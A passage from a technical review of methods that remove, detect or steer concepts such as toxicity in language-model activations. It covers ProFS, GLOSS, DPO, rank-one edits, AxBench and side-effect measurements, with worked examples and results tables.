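| 10 | 42.57 (6.82) | 31.20 | 47.72 (4.09) |
| 20 | 38.65 (4.67) | 31.95 | 47.52 (3.97) |
| 50 | 30.64 (3.48) | 31.37 | 47.38 (3.25) |
| 100 | 28.62 (3.33) | 32.37 | 46.12 (2.68) |
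| 500 | 26.83 (0.89) | 32.50 | 37.61 (1.03) |
| 1,000 | 26.62 (0.66) | 32.26 | 37.61 (0.54) |

With 50 pairs, ProFS achieved 82 per cent of the toxicity reduction it achieved with 500. The evidence for smaller samples is weaker. Five pairs lowered toxicity by 7 points on average, but results varied by about 4 points between samples, and ten pairs did no better. Five pairs also caused more than half of the eventual rise in perplexity, which would be expected if a poor estimate of the subspace removes unrelated content.

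Uppaal and colleagues also compared the subspaces themselves. With P₀ for the projection from a reference sample of 500 pairs, they computed

‖PP₀‖ / ‖P₀‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They report very high values for other samples of 50 and 500 pairs. For subspaces of equal dimension, this measure is the square root of the average squared cosine, so it makes moderate agreement look better than it is: an average of 0.64 appears as 0.80.

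GPT-2 seems to need fewer pairs than the wider models that Duan and colleagues tested GLOSS on. If the fall in toxicity were proportional to the overlap, the results with 50 and 500 pairs would imply a signal ratio of about 85 for GPT-2 but only about 13 for Qwen3-8B, which has four times as many dimensions. The comparison is rough because ProFS and GLOSS are different methods, but it counts against Uppaal and colleagues' expectation that recovery improves with width.

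With half the labels reversed, ProFS still lowered toxicity to 28.15 per cent. Toxicity with DPO rose from 37.61 per cent with correct labels to 51.40 per cent, which is higher than the unedited model's.

DPO does much better with more data. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium on all 24,576 pairs and reduced its toxicity from 0.545 to 0.210, while perplexity rose by about 7 per cent. When Singh and colleagues evaluated the edited GPT-2 that Uppaal and colleagues released, toxicity fell from 54.25 to 24.49 per cent and perplexity rose by 11 per cent. The results are roughly comparable because both teams scored 20 generated tokens on the same prompts. ProFS therefore has the clearest advantage over DPO when there are few pairs or the labels are unreliable.

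### Which layers to edit

The result depends strongly on the layers that ProFS edits:

| Layers edited | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00 | 29.70 |
| 1 to 10 | 74.63 | 38.41 |
| 5 to 15 | 44.81 | 30.06 |
| 10 to 20 | 32.04 | 30.37 |
| 15 to 24 | 26.83 | 32.50 |
| 1 to 24 | 49.80 | 46.25 |

The figures for layers 15 to 24 are identical to the main results, which shows that Uppaal and colleagues started at layer 15.

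Editing layers 1 to 10 made the model much more toxic. ProFS removes whichever directions come first in the SVD, and in the lowest layers these may not be toxic. All later layers then receive damaged input. If fluency matters more than the largest possible reduction in toxicity, layers 10 to 20 are a better choice than 15 to 24, because editing them gives three quarters of the reduction in toxicity with a quarter of the increase in perplexity.

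### Is ProFS a denoised DPO step?

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS approximates the first step of DPO training with the noise removed. They use a simplified model that multiplies a hidden activation x by a weight matrix W and then scores each token y:

P(y given x) ∝ exp(e_y·Wx)

For pairs of a toxic token yᵢ⁺ and a harmless token yᵢ⁻, the first DPO step changes W in proportion to

−Σᵢ [ e(yᵢ⁺)(xᵢ⁺)ᵀ − e(yᵢ⁻)(xᵢ⁻)ᵀ ]

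where e(y) is the output embedding of y. They then substitute the ProFS factor model for xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻. The result contains the toxic directions B, mixed with the corpus mean, context and noise. On this view, DPO removes B noisily, while ProFS first estimates B with SVD and then removes it cleanly.

The derivation by Uppaal and colleagues has serious problems. It covers a single predicted token, but DPO compares two continuations of the same prompt. At the first token, the model has read only that prompt, so xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are identical and the factor model's toxic term is zero. The term can be nonzero only at later tokens, after the two texts have diverged.

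The other problem is that B belongs to the input side of W, while ProFS edits the output side. In a product exᵀ, x corresponds to what W takes in and e to what it puts out. Because B comes from x, removing it would require W(I − P), but ProFS computes (I − P)W. In GPT-2 medium the two sides also differ in size, since the MLP output matrix takes in 4,096 coefficients and puts out 1,024 numbers.

A connection through the left-hand factor is more promising. With a shared activation xᵢ, the step becomes

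−Σᵢ [ e(yᵢ⁺) − e(yᵢ⁻) ] xᵢᵀ

The bracket is the difference between the output embeddings of a toxic and a harmless token, and it is on the side that ProFS edits. However, when applied to a new activation z, the DPO step gives a correction proportional to xᵢ·z, so it is strong in contexts that resemble the training prompts and weak elsewhere. ProFS instead removes the same directions in every context.

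This connection has some experimental support. Uppaal and colleagues computed the first DPO gradient for the real MLP output weights and found that, on the output side, the ProFS subspace accounted for much more of this gradient than of a random matrix, especially in later layers. A random matrix is an easy baseline to beat, though, because DPO gradients consist largely of differences between token embeddings. A subspace computed from pairs that differ only in topic would be a better control.

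The results with reversed labels also show that the first step is a poor predictor of the effect of complete training. With half the labels wrong, the first step largely cancels out, so the rise in toxicity above the unedited model's level must come mostly from later steps.

### How DPO changes a trained model

Yang and colleagues compared four models before and after DPO training: GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral 7B. Every MLP output weight vector had a cosine of 0.99 with its earlier version. If DPO had projected out a subspace containing a quarter of a vector's squared length, the cosine would have been √0.75, or about 0.87. Unlike ProFS, DPO therefore leaves toxic directions in the output weights and mainly changes the coefficients with which the model adds the weight vectors together.

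Lee, Bai and colleagues attributed the effect of DPO to lower coefficients for a few toxic vectors. To test this, Yang and colleagues took the 256 vectors closest to a toxicity probe and set their coefficients in the original models to their average values after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5 per cent of DPO's effect in Gemma, 3 per cent in Llama, 17 per cent in Mistral and 24 per cent in GPT-2.

They then changed the coefficients of every vector whose contribution along the probe had fallen after DPO. Some of these vectors point towards toxicity and others away from it, and their coefficients can be positive or negative. This lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 (0.139 against 0.210) and Mistral (0.138 against 0.191), and slightly less in the other two models. This selection makes a large reduction more likely, because it leaves out the 42 to 48 per cent of vectors whose contribution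 rose. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that many small changes produce most of DPO's effect.

### How toxicity returns after vectors are silenced

When Duan and colleagues switched off the 500 most toxic vectors, toxicity fell by only 0.04 to 0.08, whereas ProFS lowered it by 0.21 on GPT-2. The large number of contributing vectors also helps to explain why switching off 500 of them had such a small effect.

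The remaining vectors can combine to rebuild toxic content. For example, suppose the first axis is toxic, the second is harmless, and a block still has the output vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3). Each has a cosine of only 0.32 with the toxic axis, so a search for toxic vectors would probably miss both. If the block adds them with equal coefficients, the harmless parts cancel and the sum is (2, 0), which is entirely toxic. Projection changes the vectors to (0, 3) and (0, −3), and no combination of these has a toxic component.

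GPT-2 medium has 4,096 output vectors per layer in a space of 1,024 dimensions, so after a few hundred are deleted, the rest can probably still combine to produce any direction. But the algebra only proves that rebuilding is possible. The model might build nothing new and keep using the many remaining vectors that already contributed a little toxicity.

Projection does not remove all toxicity. GPT-2 still had a toxicity score of 26.83 per cent after ProFS. The attention blocks, the unedited layers, errors in the estimated directions and kinds of toxicity outside the subspace could all contribute to the remaining toxicity, and the published results do not separate their effects.

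### GLOSS on newer models

GLOSS projects one subspace, pooled from several layers, out of the MLP output weights. Duan and colleagues compared it with DPO, ProFS and a random subspace of the same size. DPO used 2,000 pairs, while ProFS and GLOSS used 500. The table gives toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Unedited | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 | 0.368 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.473 |
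| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.473 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.458 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 0.413 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.414 |

GLOSS had the lowest toxicity on every model. Its lead over ProFS ranged from 0.091 on GPT-J to 0.003 on Gemma2. Duan and colleagues don't report how much results varied between samples, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. Removing a random subspace changed toxicity by at most 0.014.

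GLOSS raised perplexity by between 5 per cent (Qwen3-14B) and 18 per cent (Qwen3-4B). Duan and colleagues also measured the variety of word sequences in the generated text, which falls when a model repeats itself. On Llama-3.1-8B, this score fell from 5.442 to 5.165 with GLOSS and to 4.243 with ProFS. On all six models, removing the random subspace raised perplexity and reduced variety more than GLOSS did. This may be because models rarely use the directions for obscenities when processing encyclopedic text, so removing them does less harm than removing other directions.

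The loss is larger by another measure. Duan and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the word frequencies of generated text with those of a Wikipedia text on the same subject. On Qwen3-14B, GLOSS lowered this similarity from 0.486 to 0.378, while raising perplexity by only 5 per cent.

Self-Examination, which doesn't change the model, did almost as well. The model checks its own output for harm, tries again up to three times if it finds any, and refuses to answer if every attempt fails. Toxicity ranged from 0.242 to 0.304 across the six models. GLOSS had lower toxicity on five of them, but Self-Examination left perplexity and variety almost unchanged. It requires extra computation and causes some refusals. For a developer who wants cleaner output and controls how people use the model, it is a serious alternative to projection.

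### A gradient subspace at the last layer

Singh and colleagues used the first singular vectors of toxic tokens' gradients instead of activation differences, and applied the activation edit after the last layer. They compared this edit with ProFS, using the models that Uppaal and colleagues had edited, and also applied both edits together. Each table cell gives toxicity in per cent, followed by perplexity.

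| Model | Unedited | ProFS | Gradient subspace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.39 / 7.71 | 34.78 / 8.94 | 31.39 / 9.19 | 29.68 / 9.23 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 39.29 / 8.96 | 28.73 / 10.52 | 25.94 / 12.18 | 26.24 / 10.76 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50.89 / 13.35 | 42.33 / 16.01 | 36.21 / 15.31 | 33.99 / 17.48 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54.25 / 30.01 | 24.49 / 33.46 | 53.93 / 30.16 | 24.61 / 34.19 |

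ProFS cut toxicity by 55 per cent on GPT-2 but by only 17 to 31 per cent on the three larger models. The ProFS experiments on sample size, reversed labels and layers all used GPT-2.

The gradient subspace, by contrast, lowered toxicity more than ProFS on the larger models but did almost nothing on GPT-2. Singh and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity for this kind of control, but this is unlikely because ProFS succeeded on GPT-2. Perplexity on GPT-2 hardly changed either, so the edit probably removed very little. A poorly chosen subspace or a strength set too low would explain both results.

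Combining the two edits lowered toxicity more than either edit alone on Mistral 7B and GPT-J. This is probably because the subspaces differ or because the final projection removes toxicity that reaches the last layer through unedited parts of the model.

In tests on Mistral 7B, toxicity fell steadily as Singh and colleagues increased β, while perplexity rose sharply from about β = 0.7. They chose β = 0.5 for this model, which leaves half of the component in place. They also tried applying the edit only when a classifier predicted toxic output, which is not possible with a permanent weight edit. The conditional edit gave lower toxicity than the constant edit (28.60 against 31.39 per cent) and lower perplexity (8.58 against 9.19).

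### A rank-one edit

Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, edit weights without SVD or projection. Their method, TRNE (Toxicity Reduction via Neuron Editing), averages the vectors that an output matrix W takes in for toxic and for neutral prompts. With μ_T and μ_N for these averages and δ = μ_T − μ_N, the edit is

W′ = W − α · δμ_Tᵀ / (‖μ_T‖² + ε)

where α is the strength and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It is a rank-one edit because every row of δμ_Tᵀ is a multiple of the same vector.

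As printed, the formula works only for square matrices, because δ has the size of the matrix's input and not of its output. MLP output matrices are not square. Replacing δ with Wδ would fix this. Ignoring ε, the edited matrix would then turn an input x into

Wx − α · (μ_T·x / ‖μ_T‖²) · Wδ

With α = 1, the average toxic input μ_T would produce Wμ_N, the average neutral output.

The edit probably changes neutral inputs too, although Beniwal and Singh expect these to be orthogonal to μ_T and so pass through unchanged. Uppaal and colleagues found that average toxic and harmless activations in GPT-2 point in almost the same direction. If the same is true of μ_T and μ_N and they have similar lengths, the factor μ_T·x / ‖μ_T‖² is close to 1 for neutral inputs too. The edit would then subtract nearly the same vector from every input, which is closer to steering than to removal.

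The results on five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters were mixed. Editing the MLP weights of ten layers of TinyLlama at strength 2 reduced the share of outputs that the PolyGuard classifier called unsafe from 44.6 to 29.8 per cent, while perplexity rose from 17.59 to 19.45. On Gemma-2-2B, editing five layers at the same strength reduced the unsafe share from 28.2 to 24.8 per cent and barely changed perplexity. But this 3.4-point drop is not much larger than the variation between runs. The unsafe share for the unedited Llama-3.2-3B was 37.8 per cent in one run and 39.8 in another.

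High strengths severely damaged the models' ability to predict text. At strength 20 in ten layers, the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 22 to 9,297, and its share of unsafe outputs fell to zero. The same setting raised Gemma's perplexity from 30 to 1,745, but its share of unsafe outputs rose by 21 percentage points.

### Automatic scorers and lost abilities

Even when an edited model stays coherent, its toxicity score depends on which classifier scores it. Beniwal and Singh found that scores from two classifiers, PolyGuard and LlamaGuard, differed by 25 to 40 percentage points on identical outputs. When they edited attention weights instead of MLP weights, the scores improved under LlamaGuard but worsened under PolyGuard. They suggest that PolyGuard also penalises evasive answers and refusals.

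Language models used as judges can also be unreliable. Uppaal and colleagues show two replies from Mistral 7B to a user who wants to steal coworkers' banking passwords. GPT-4 preferred the edited model's reply, which says first that the user can't do it, then that the attempt would probably succeed, and finally that the user would probably get caught. The main results for ProFS, GLOSS, the gradient subspace and TRNE include no human ratings.

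The models are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and most are base models, which continue a text instead of answering like a trained assistant. Beniwal and Singh tested instruction-tuned models, but none with more than 3 billion parameters. Whether projection works as well on much larger assistants is an open question.

Standard tests of ability can miss damage. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, using the gradient subspace raised the fine-tuned Mistral's perplexity by 36 per cent but did not change its average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks. ProFS caused a small loss on such tasks. The individual task scores that Uppaal and colleagues report for Mistral 7B average 64.2 per cent before the edit and 63.2 per cent after it, and accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 83.8 to 81.8 per cent.

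A model may also need the directions that an edit removes. Moderating comments, summarising a court case about harassment and explaining why a slur hurts people all require some representation of toxic language. Uppaal and colleagues asked an edited Mistral 7B about the origin of an obscenity and the harm that offensive words cause. It answered both questions, which is encouraging, but two prompts are not a systematic test. Removing directions can also weaken a model's safeguards, so developers need to test those again after any edit. To check whether the model keeps its useful abilities, they could measure perplexity on harmless texts that contain the relevant vocabulary, such as medical advice, novels and court reports. Wikipedia articles do not adequately represent these texts.

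## Steering and detection with principal components

Besides removing a concept direction, a developer can use it to detect the concept or to steer the model. Let v̂ be a unit vector that estimates the direction, x the activation of a text, τ a threshold and α a strength. The detector flags the text if

v̂·x > τ

and steering replaces each activation h during generation with

h′ = h + αv̂

A negative α weakens the concept. Unlike removal, steering also changes activations that need no change.

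### How an inaccurate direction divides the push

As before, b is the true concept direction and w the direction of the error in v̂. If θ is the angle between v̂ and b, then

αv̂ = α cos θ · b + α sin θ · w

A steering push of size α therefore moves the activation by α cos θ along the concept and α sin θ along another direction, w. The overlap from the earlier sections is cos² θ. In the worked example, 500 pairs give an overlap of 0.81, so a push of size 1 moves the activation by 0.90 along the concept and 0.44 along w. With 50 pairs, the overlap is 0.26, and the same push moves it by 0.51 along the concept and 0.86 along w.

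A developer can make up for the lost push by raising α, which removal does not allow, but this also increases the error. For every unit the activation moves along the concept, it moves tan θ units along w, which is 0.48 at an overlap of 0.81 and 1.69 at an overlap of 0.26. The damage depends on what w contains, since a topic is likely to appear in the text while random noise may have little effect on it.

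### Scoring one text at a time

The rows of a difference matrix compare two texts with much the same context, but a detector has only one text. Any context that cancelled in the differences therefore returns. In the ProFS factor model, the score of a toxic text is

v̂·x = a(v̂·μ) + v̂·Bf + v̂·Cg + v̂·u

Only the second term comes from toxicity. The first is zero if v̂ is orthogonal to the corpus mean μ, as it is after the ProFS projection, but nothing removes the context term v̂·Cg. Suppose v̂ is tilted 6 degrees from the toxic direction towards a topic direction. If toxicity adds 2 to an activation and the topic component varies by ±20 between texts, the topic changes the score by about ±2, as much as toxicity does. A detector built from pairs therefore needs testing on unpaired texts about many subjects.

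The best direction for detection can also differ from the concept direction. Suppose toxic texts average 1 higher than harmless ones on the first coordinate and the same on the second. Within each group, each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The mean difference, (1, 0), separates the groups by one standard deviation. The combination x₁ − 0.9x₂ separates them by 2.3, because subtracting the second coordinate cancels most of the noise in the first, leaving a variance of 0.19. A trained classifier would find this combination, but steering with it would put 45 per cent of the push's squared length into the second coordinate, which is unrelated to toxicity.

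### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts, using two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts. GPT-4o mini wrote the half that express the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the other half in response to separately chosen instructions, so the texts do not form matched pairs.

The benchmark includes two PCA methods. The first, labelled PCA, subtracts the average activation of the positive texts from each of their activations and takes the first principal component. The second, LAT (linear artificial tomography), is the random-pair method of Zou and colleagues, with each difference scaled to length 1 before centred PCA. Both differ from ProFS, which uses an uncentred SVD of matched differences.

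The detection measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Steering scores run from 0 to 2. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
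| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

ReFT-r1 trains one direction for detection and steering at once. For detection, "prompting" means asking a language model to rate the text. For steering, it means adding an instruction that a language model wrote for the concept.

PCA's weak results are unsurprising because every text in its matrix contains the concept, so centring removes the shift that the texts share. LAT includes pairs that differ in the concept, but those pairs also differ in many other ways. The choice of sign may also have lowered both averages. Wu and colleagues define the two directions without a rule for choosing the sign, and reversing a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 gives an AUROC of 0.1.

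High detection scores were fairly easy to reach on this benchmark. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so many of the concepts must be recognisable from vocabulary alone.

Detection becomes harder when the concept is rare, as toxicity is in most text. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, which reduced the share of positives to about 1 per cent, and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at several layers. Across those layers, the F1 of the mean-difference method fell from 0.90–0.93 on balanced data to 0.71–0.79, and that of PCA fell from 0.70–0.77 to 0.04–0.16. Even on balanced data, PCA was barely useful, because flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67.

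Methods that detected well did not always steer well. The linear classifier almost matched the mean difference at detection but steered less well than PCA. Noise cancellation, as in the two-coordinate example, could explain this. Similarly, choosing the sparse autoencoder's latent by its detection score on the training texts raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

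PCA and LAT may get their steering scores without steering the model at all. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, using training pairs in which both responses answer the same instruction. At layer 20 of the smaller model, neither PCA nor LAT raised the overall score by as much as 0.1 over the unsteered model.

### A comparison with unequal lengths

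Im and Li ran multiple-choice experiments with matched pairs on seven behaviours, including corrigibility, refusal and wealth-seeking. They compared the mean difference with the first principal component of the pair differences, the first component of all the pooled activations, and a trained classifier. The mean difference gave the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours. On refusal, it reached 90 per cent, compared with 64 for the component of the differences, 66 for the pooled component and 80 for the classifier.

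The mean difference's margin probably overstates the advantage of its direction, because the vectors had different lengths. Im and Li scaled both principal components to length 1 but left the mean difference at its natural length, and they multiplied all three vectors by at most 3. If the mean difference had length 5, for example, it could push activations five times as far as either principal component.

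The results suggest that the PCA vectors were too short to have much effect. The two components came from different matrices, yet their average probabilities for the desired answer were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on every behaviour. On refusal, adding the component of the differences gave 64.5 per cent and subtracting it gave 63.0 per cent. An irrelevant direction would produce the same pattern, so the experiment can't distinguish a wrong direction from a vector that is too short. The classifier's vector was also much shorter than the mean difference, and Im and Li give this as a reason for its smaller effect.

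GPT-4 rated how strongly the answers to open-ended questions showed each behaviour. The mean difference had the largest effect on four behaviours and the classifier on three. Neither principal component had the largest effect on any behaviour, but the unequal lengths affect this comparison too.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' study of code correctness, the mean difference also outperformed centred PCA. Differences in the length of the directions could not have affected this result, because a direction's length does not change how it ranks candidate programs. The evidence against centred PCA is therefore stronger for detection than for steering, where it comes from the multiple-choice experiments.

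### The same push for every direction

Xenos and colleagues gave all additive vectors the same length when comparing steering methods. They scaled each vector to a fraction of the activation's length and tried fractions from 0 to 1 for every method.

The one they call RepE subtracts the average reference activation from each target activation and takes the first right singular vector without further centring. With m for the mean difference and C₊ for the covariance of the target activations, this vector is the leading eigenvector of

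C₊ + mmᵀ

so it keeps the shift that centred PCA discards. The other baseline, labelled PCA, uses the first k principal components of the target activations, centred on their own average, with k tuned for each concept.

The table gives nine of the twelve combinations of model and domain. All scores except those for AxBench run from 0 to 100. For personality and emotion, a strength counts only if fluency and relevance to the task both stay above 85.

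| Domain and model | Unsteered | Mean difference | RepE | PCA | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9 | 75.2 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 75.2 |
| Personality, Qwen3-8B | 67.7 | 77.2 | 71.8 | 81.2 | 85.8 |
| Personality, Gemma-2-9B | 60.7 | 77.2 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 70.4 |
| Emotion, Llama-3.1-8B | 16.5 | 58.6 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 74.3 |
| Emotion, Qwen3-8B | 19.7 | 61.9 | 60.7 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
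| Emotion, Gemma-2-9B | 23.2 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 76.7 |
| AxBench, Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma-2-9B | 79.5 | 84.8 | 79.9 | 85.7 | 71.9 |

RepE scored lower than the mean difference in all nine comparisons, but often only slightly. On emotions, the gap was at most 2.2 points. The two vectors may have been nearly identical in some cases. For "surprise" in Gemma, both had the same top three tokens, "wow", "trembling" and "prelude". An uncentred first component can therefore steer almost as well as the mean difference, but the table gives no reason to prefer it.

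PCA beat the mean difference in seven of the nine. This seems to contradict AxBench, but AxBench adds a single component, while Xenos and colleagues tune k, often to 16 or 32 on the personality traits. They must then combine these components into one vector, presumably by projecting the target's displacement onto the components' span, as in their own method. If so, the mean still supplies the direction and the components filter it. In a separate experiment, projecting the ordinary mean difference onto their contrastive covariance subspace raised its AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 on all three models, which supports the value of filtering.

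PCA's advantage also depended on the concepts. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B on five AxBench concepts, 9 per cent of PCA-steered replies near the start were fluent and expressed the concept, compared with 36 per cent for the mean difference. By the end, these shares had fallen to 4 and 10 per cent. The share fell from 91 to 71 per cent with prompting and from 93 to 80 per cent with contrastive covariance steering. PCA left the replies perfectly fluent but hardly changed them, while the mean difference increasingly made the model repeat itself.

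Xenos and colleagues used a language model for most of the scoring, but they also asked 23 people to rate 296 AxBench responses without knowing which method had produced each one. The five methods, which included PCA and the mean difference, ranked in the same order under the human ratings as under the automatic scores. The two sets of scores agreed less on individual responses, with rank correlations of 0.55 for the presence of the concept and 0.19 for fluency.

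### Which behaviours respond to steering

Even the mean difference steers some behaviours well and others hardly at all. To look for an explanation, Braun studied activations from 36 datasets, computing a steering vector from 250 pairs in each and testing it on 500 other questions. The effect on a question is how much steering increases the model's score for the desired answer relative to its score for the other one.

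Braun measured the agreement among the difference rows, which predicts success, as their average cosine with the mean difference m, and also divided the average length of the rows by the length of m. The more the rows disagree, the more they cancel in the average, so the ratio rises. It was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all rows have the same length L, the average cosine follows directly:

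average of (dᵢ·m)/(L‖m‖) = ‖m‖/L

A ratio of 2 therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.5 (a typical angle of 60 degrees), and a ratio of 4 corresponds to a cosine of 0.25 (a typical angle of about 76 degrees).

These ratios also matter for SVD. The average shift accounts for ‖m‖²/L² of the rows' squared length, which is a quarter at a ratio of 2 but a sixteenth at a ratio of 4. At a ratio of 4, a difference in topic or answer letter that accounts for a tenth of the squared length could rank above the behaviour in an uncentred SVD. The first singular vector is therefore most likely to be wrong for the behaviours that are hardest to steer with the mean difference.

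The other predictor was how well the positive and negative activations separate along m. Braun measured this with the discriminability index,

d′ = |difference between the group averages| / √(average of the two group variances)

For two normal distributions with equal variance, a threshold halfway between their means classifies 98 per cent of texts correctly when d′ = 4 but only 69 per cent when d′ = 1. Steering had a stronger effect on datasets with a higher d′ and backfired on fewer of their questions.

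Separation along some other direction is weaker evidence. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups, completely separated the activations even in a dataset where steering worked poorly. But Braun measured this on the same 1,000 activations used to find the direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, even with random labels.

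High agreement between rows does not by itself cause good steering. Prompts that began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour produced rows that agreed much more closely. For most datasets, the vector from ten such pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from the full data. Yet these vectors steered no better than those from the other prompts, probably because the instruction added a large, consistent difference to every pair. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one template, but a poor guide for choosing between templates.

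### When an accurate direction fails

Steering moved the model away from the desired answer on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Sampling error can explain little of this, since the vectors had mostly stopped changing by 150 pairs and Braun used 250.

A more likely cause is that the same push has different effects on different inputs. For a small push αv, the change in the answer score is approximately

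α g(x)·v

where g(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation of input x. Suppose g(x)·v is 1 for two thirds of the inputs and −0.5 for the rest. The average effect is 0.5 per unit of push, so steering succeeds on average, but it makes a third of the inputs worse. More pairs would estimate v more accurately without changing this. Braun similarly concludes that a single constant shift is too simple for many behaviours.

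Steering can also do harm on inputs that didn't need it. Im and Li examined questions that the unsteered model already tended to answer as desired. Adding the mean difference lowered the probability of the desired answer for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. These losses seem to come from stronger steering than the main results used, so the harm at ordinary strengths is uncertain. Steering with the refusal component in either direction left accuracy at 64 per cent, so the unsteered model was probably right about that often. If steering had lowered the probability by 33.5 points on those questions, the average across all questions could not have exceeded 78.5 per cent, but the main result is 87.5 per cent.

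Applying the push only when a detector triggers it would avoid some of this harm, but the detector's errors would then affect the steering.

### Side effects

Yang, Jiang and colleagues measured what else changes when steering strengthens a concept. Their eleven measures include fluency, relevance, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, wrongful refusals and the success of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. They expressed each decline as a share of the measure's range and averaged the eleven results.

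On both Gemma models, any activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also had a larger average decline. Side effects generally grew with strength. Methods that compute a direction directly from activations, such as the mean difference and PCA, generally had a worse trade-off than methods that train the intervention.

An average over eleven measures can hide a serious failure in one of them. If one measure fell across its whole range and the other ten stayed the same, the average decline would be only 0.09. Yang and colleagues found that one of the strongest methods, which learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token, had an average decline of 0.12 on Gemma-2-9B. For a safety application, a developer would need to check jailbreaks and refusals separately.

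The mean difference had large drawbacks relative to its benefit. The next table gives changes on scales from 0 to 2 for Gemma-2-2B. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method and language | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference, other languages | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
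| Prompting, English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompting, other languages | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Steering with the mean difference strengthened the concept equally in all languages, but its side effects were more than twice as large outside English. A developer who checked only whether the concept appeared would miss the larger side effects.

Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. Yang and colleagues therefore suspect that the directions also contain other concepts, because the effect of a general disturbance would not depend on the sign. These other concepts would be the sin θ part of the push, but a perfectly estimated direction could also have this effect if the model uses it for several purposes.

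### When a principal component is worth using

For steering with correctly labelled pairs, the mean difference is the better default. It has a definite sign and length, needs fewer pairs when the concept's strength is fairly constant, and beat a single principal component in most of these comparisons. Prompting is also worth trying first. It performed far better on AxBench, although the mean difference beat a one-line instruction on personality, emotion and truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B.

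An uncentred component is worth trying when many labels are reversed, many pairs lack the concept, or the concept's strength varies widely, since these conditions favour SVD. Determining the component's sign still requires a few reliable labels.

Several components are more useful than one when the concept has several forms. A detector can feed the k projections v₁·x, …, vₖ·x into a small classifier, which then learns k weights instead of thousands. For steering, a developer can add Pm, the projection of the mean difference m onto the span of the components. The components' signs don't affect Pm, just as they don't affect removal. But the projection can delete the concept if k is too small. In the earlier example with a constant toxic shift of 2 and topic differences of +3 or −3, the first component is the topic and m lies entirely along the second, so Pm is zero when k = 1 and equals m when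 k = 2.

A developer can check how similar the first component is to the mean difference by computing the cosine between them. If it is close to 1, the component offers no advantage for steering. If it is low, either vector could represent topic or style rather than the unwanted content, so the developer should test both on new texts. Steering tests should move activations the same distance along each vector, and detection tests should include a realistic proportion of harmless text.
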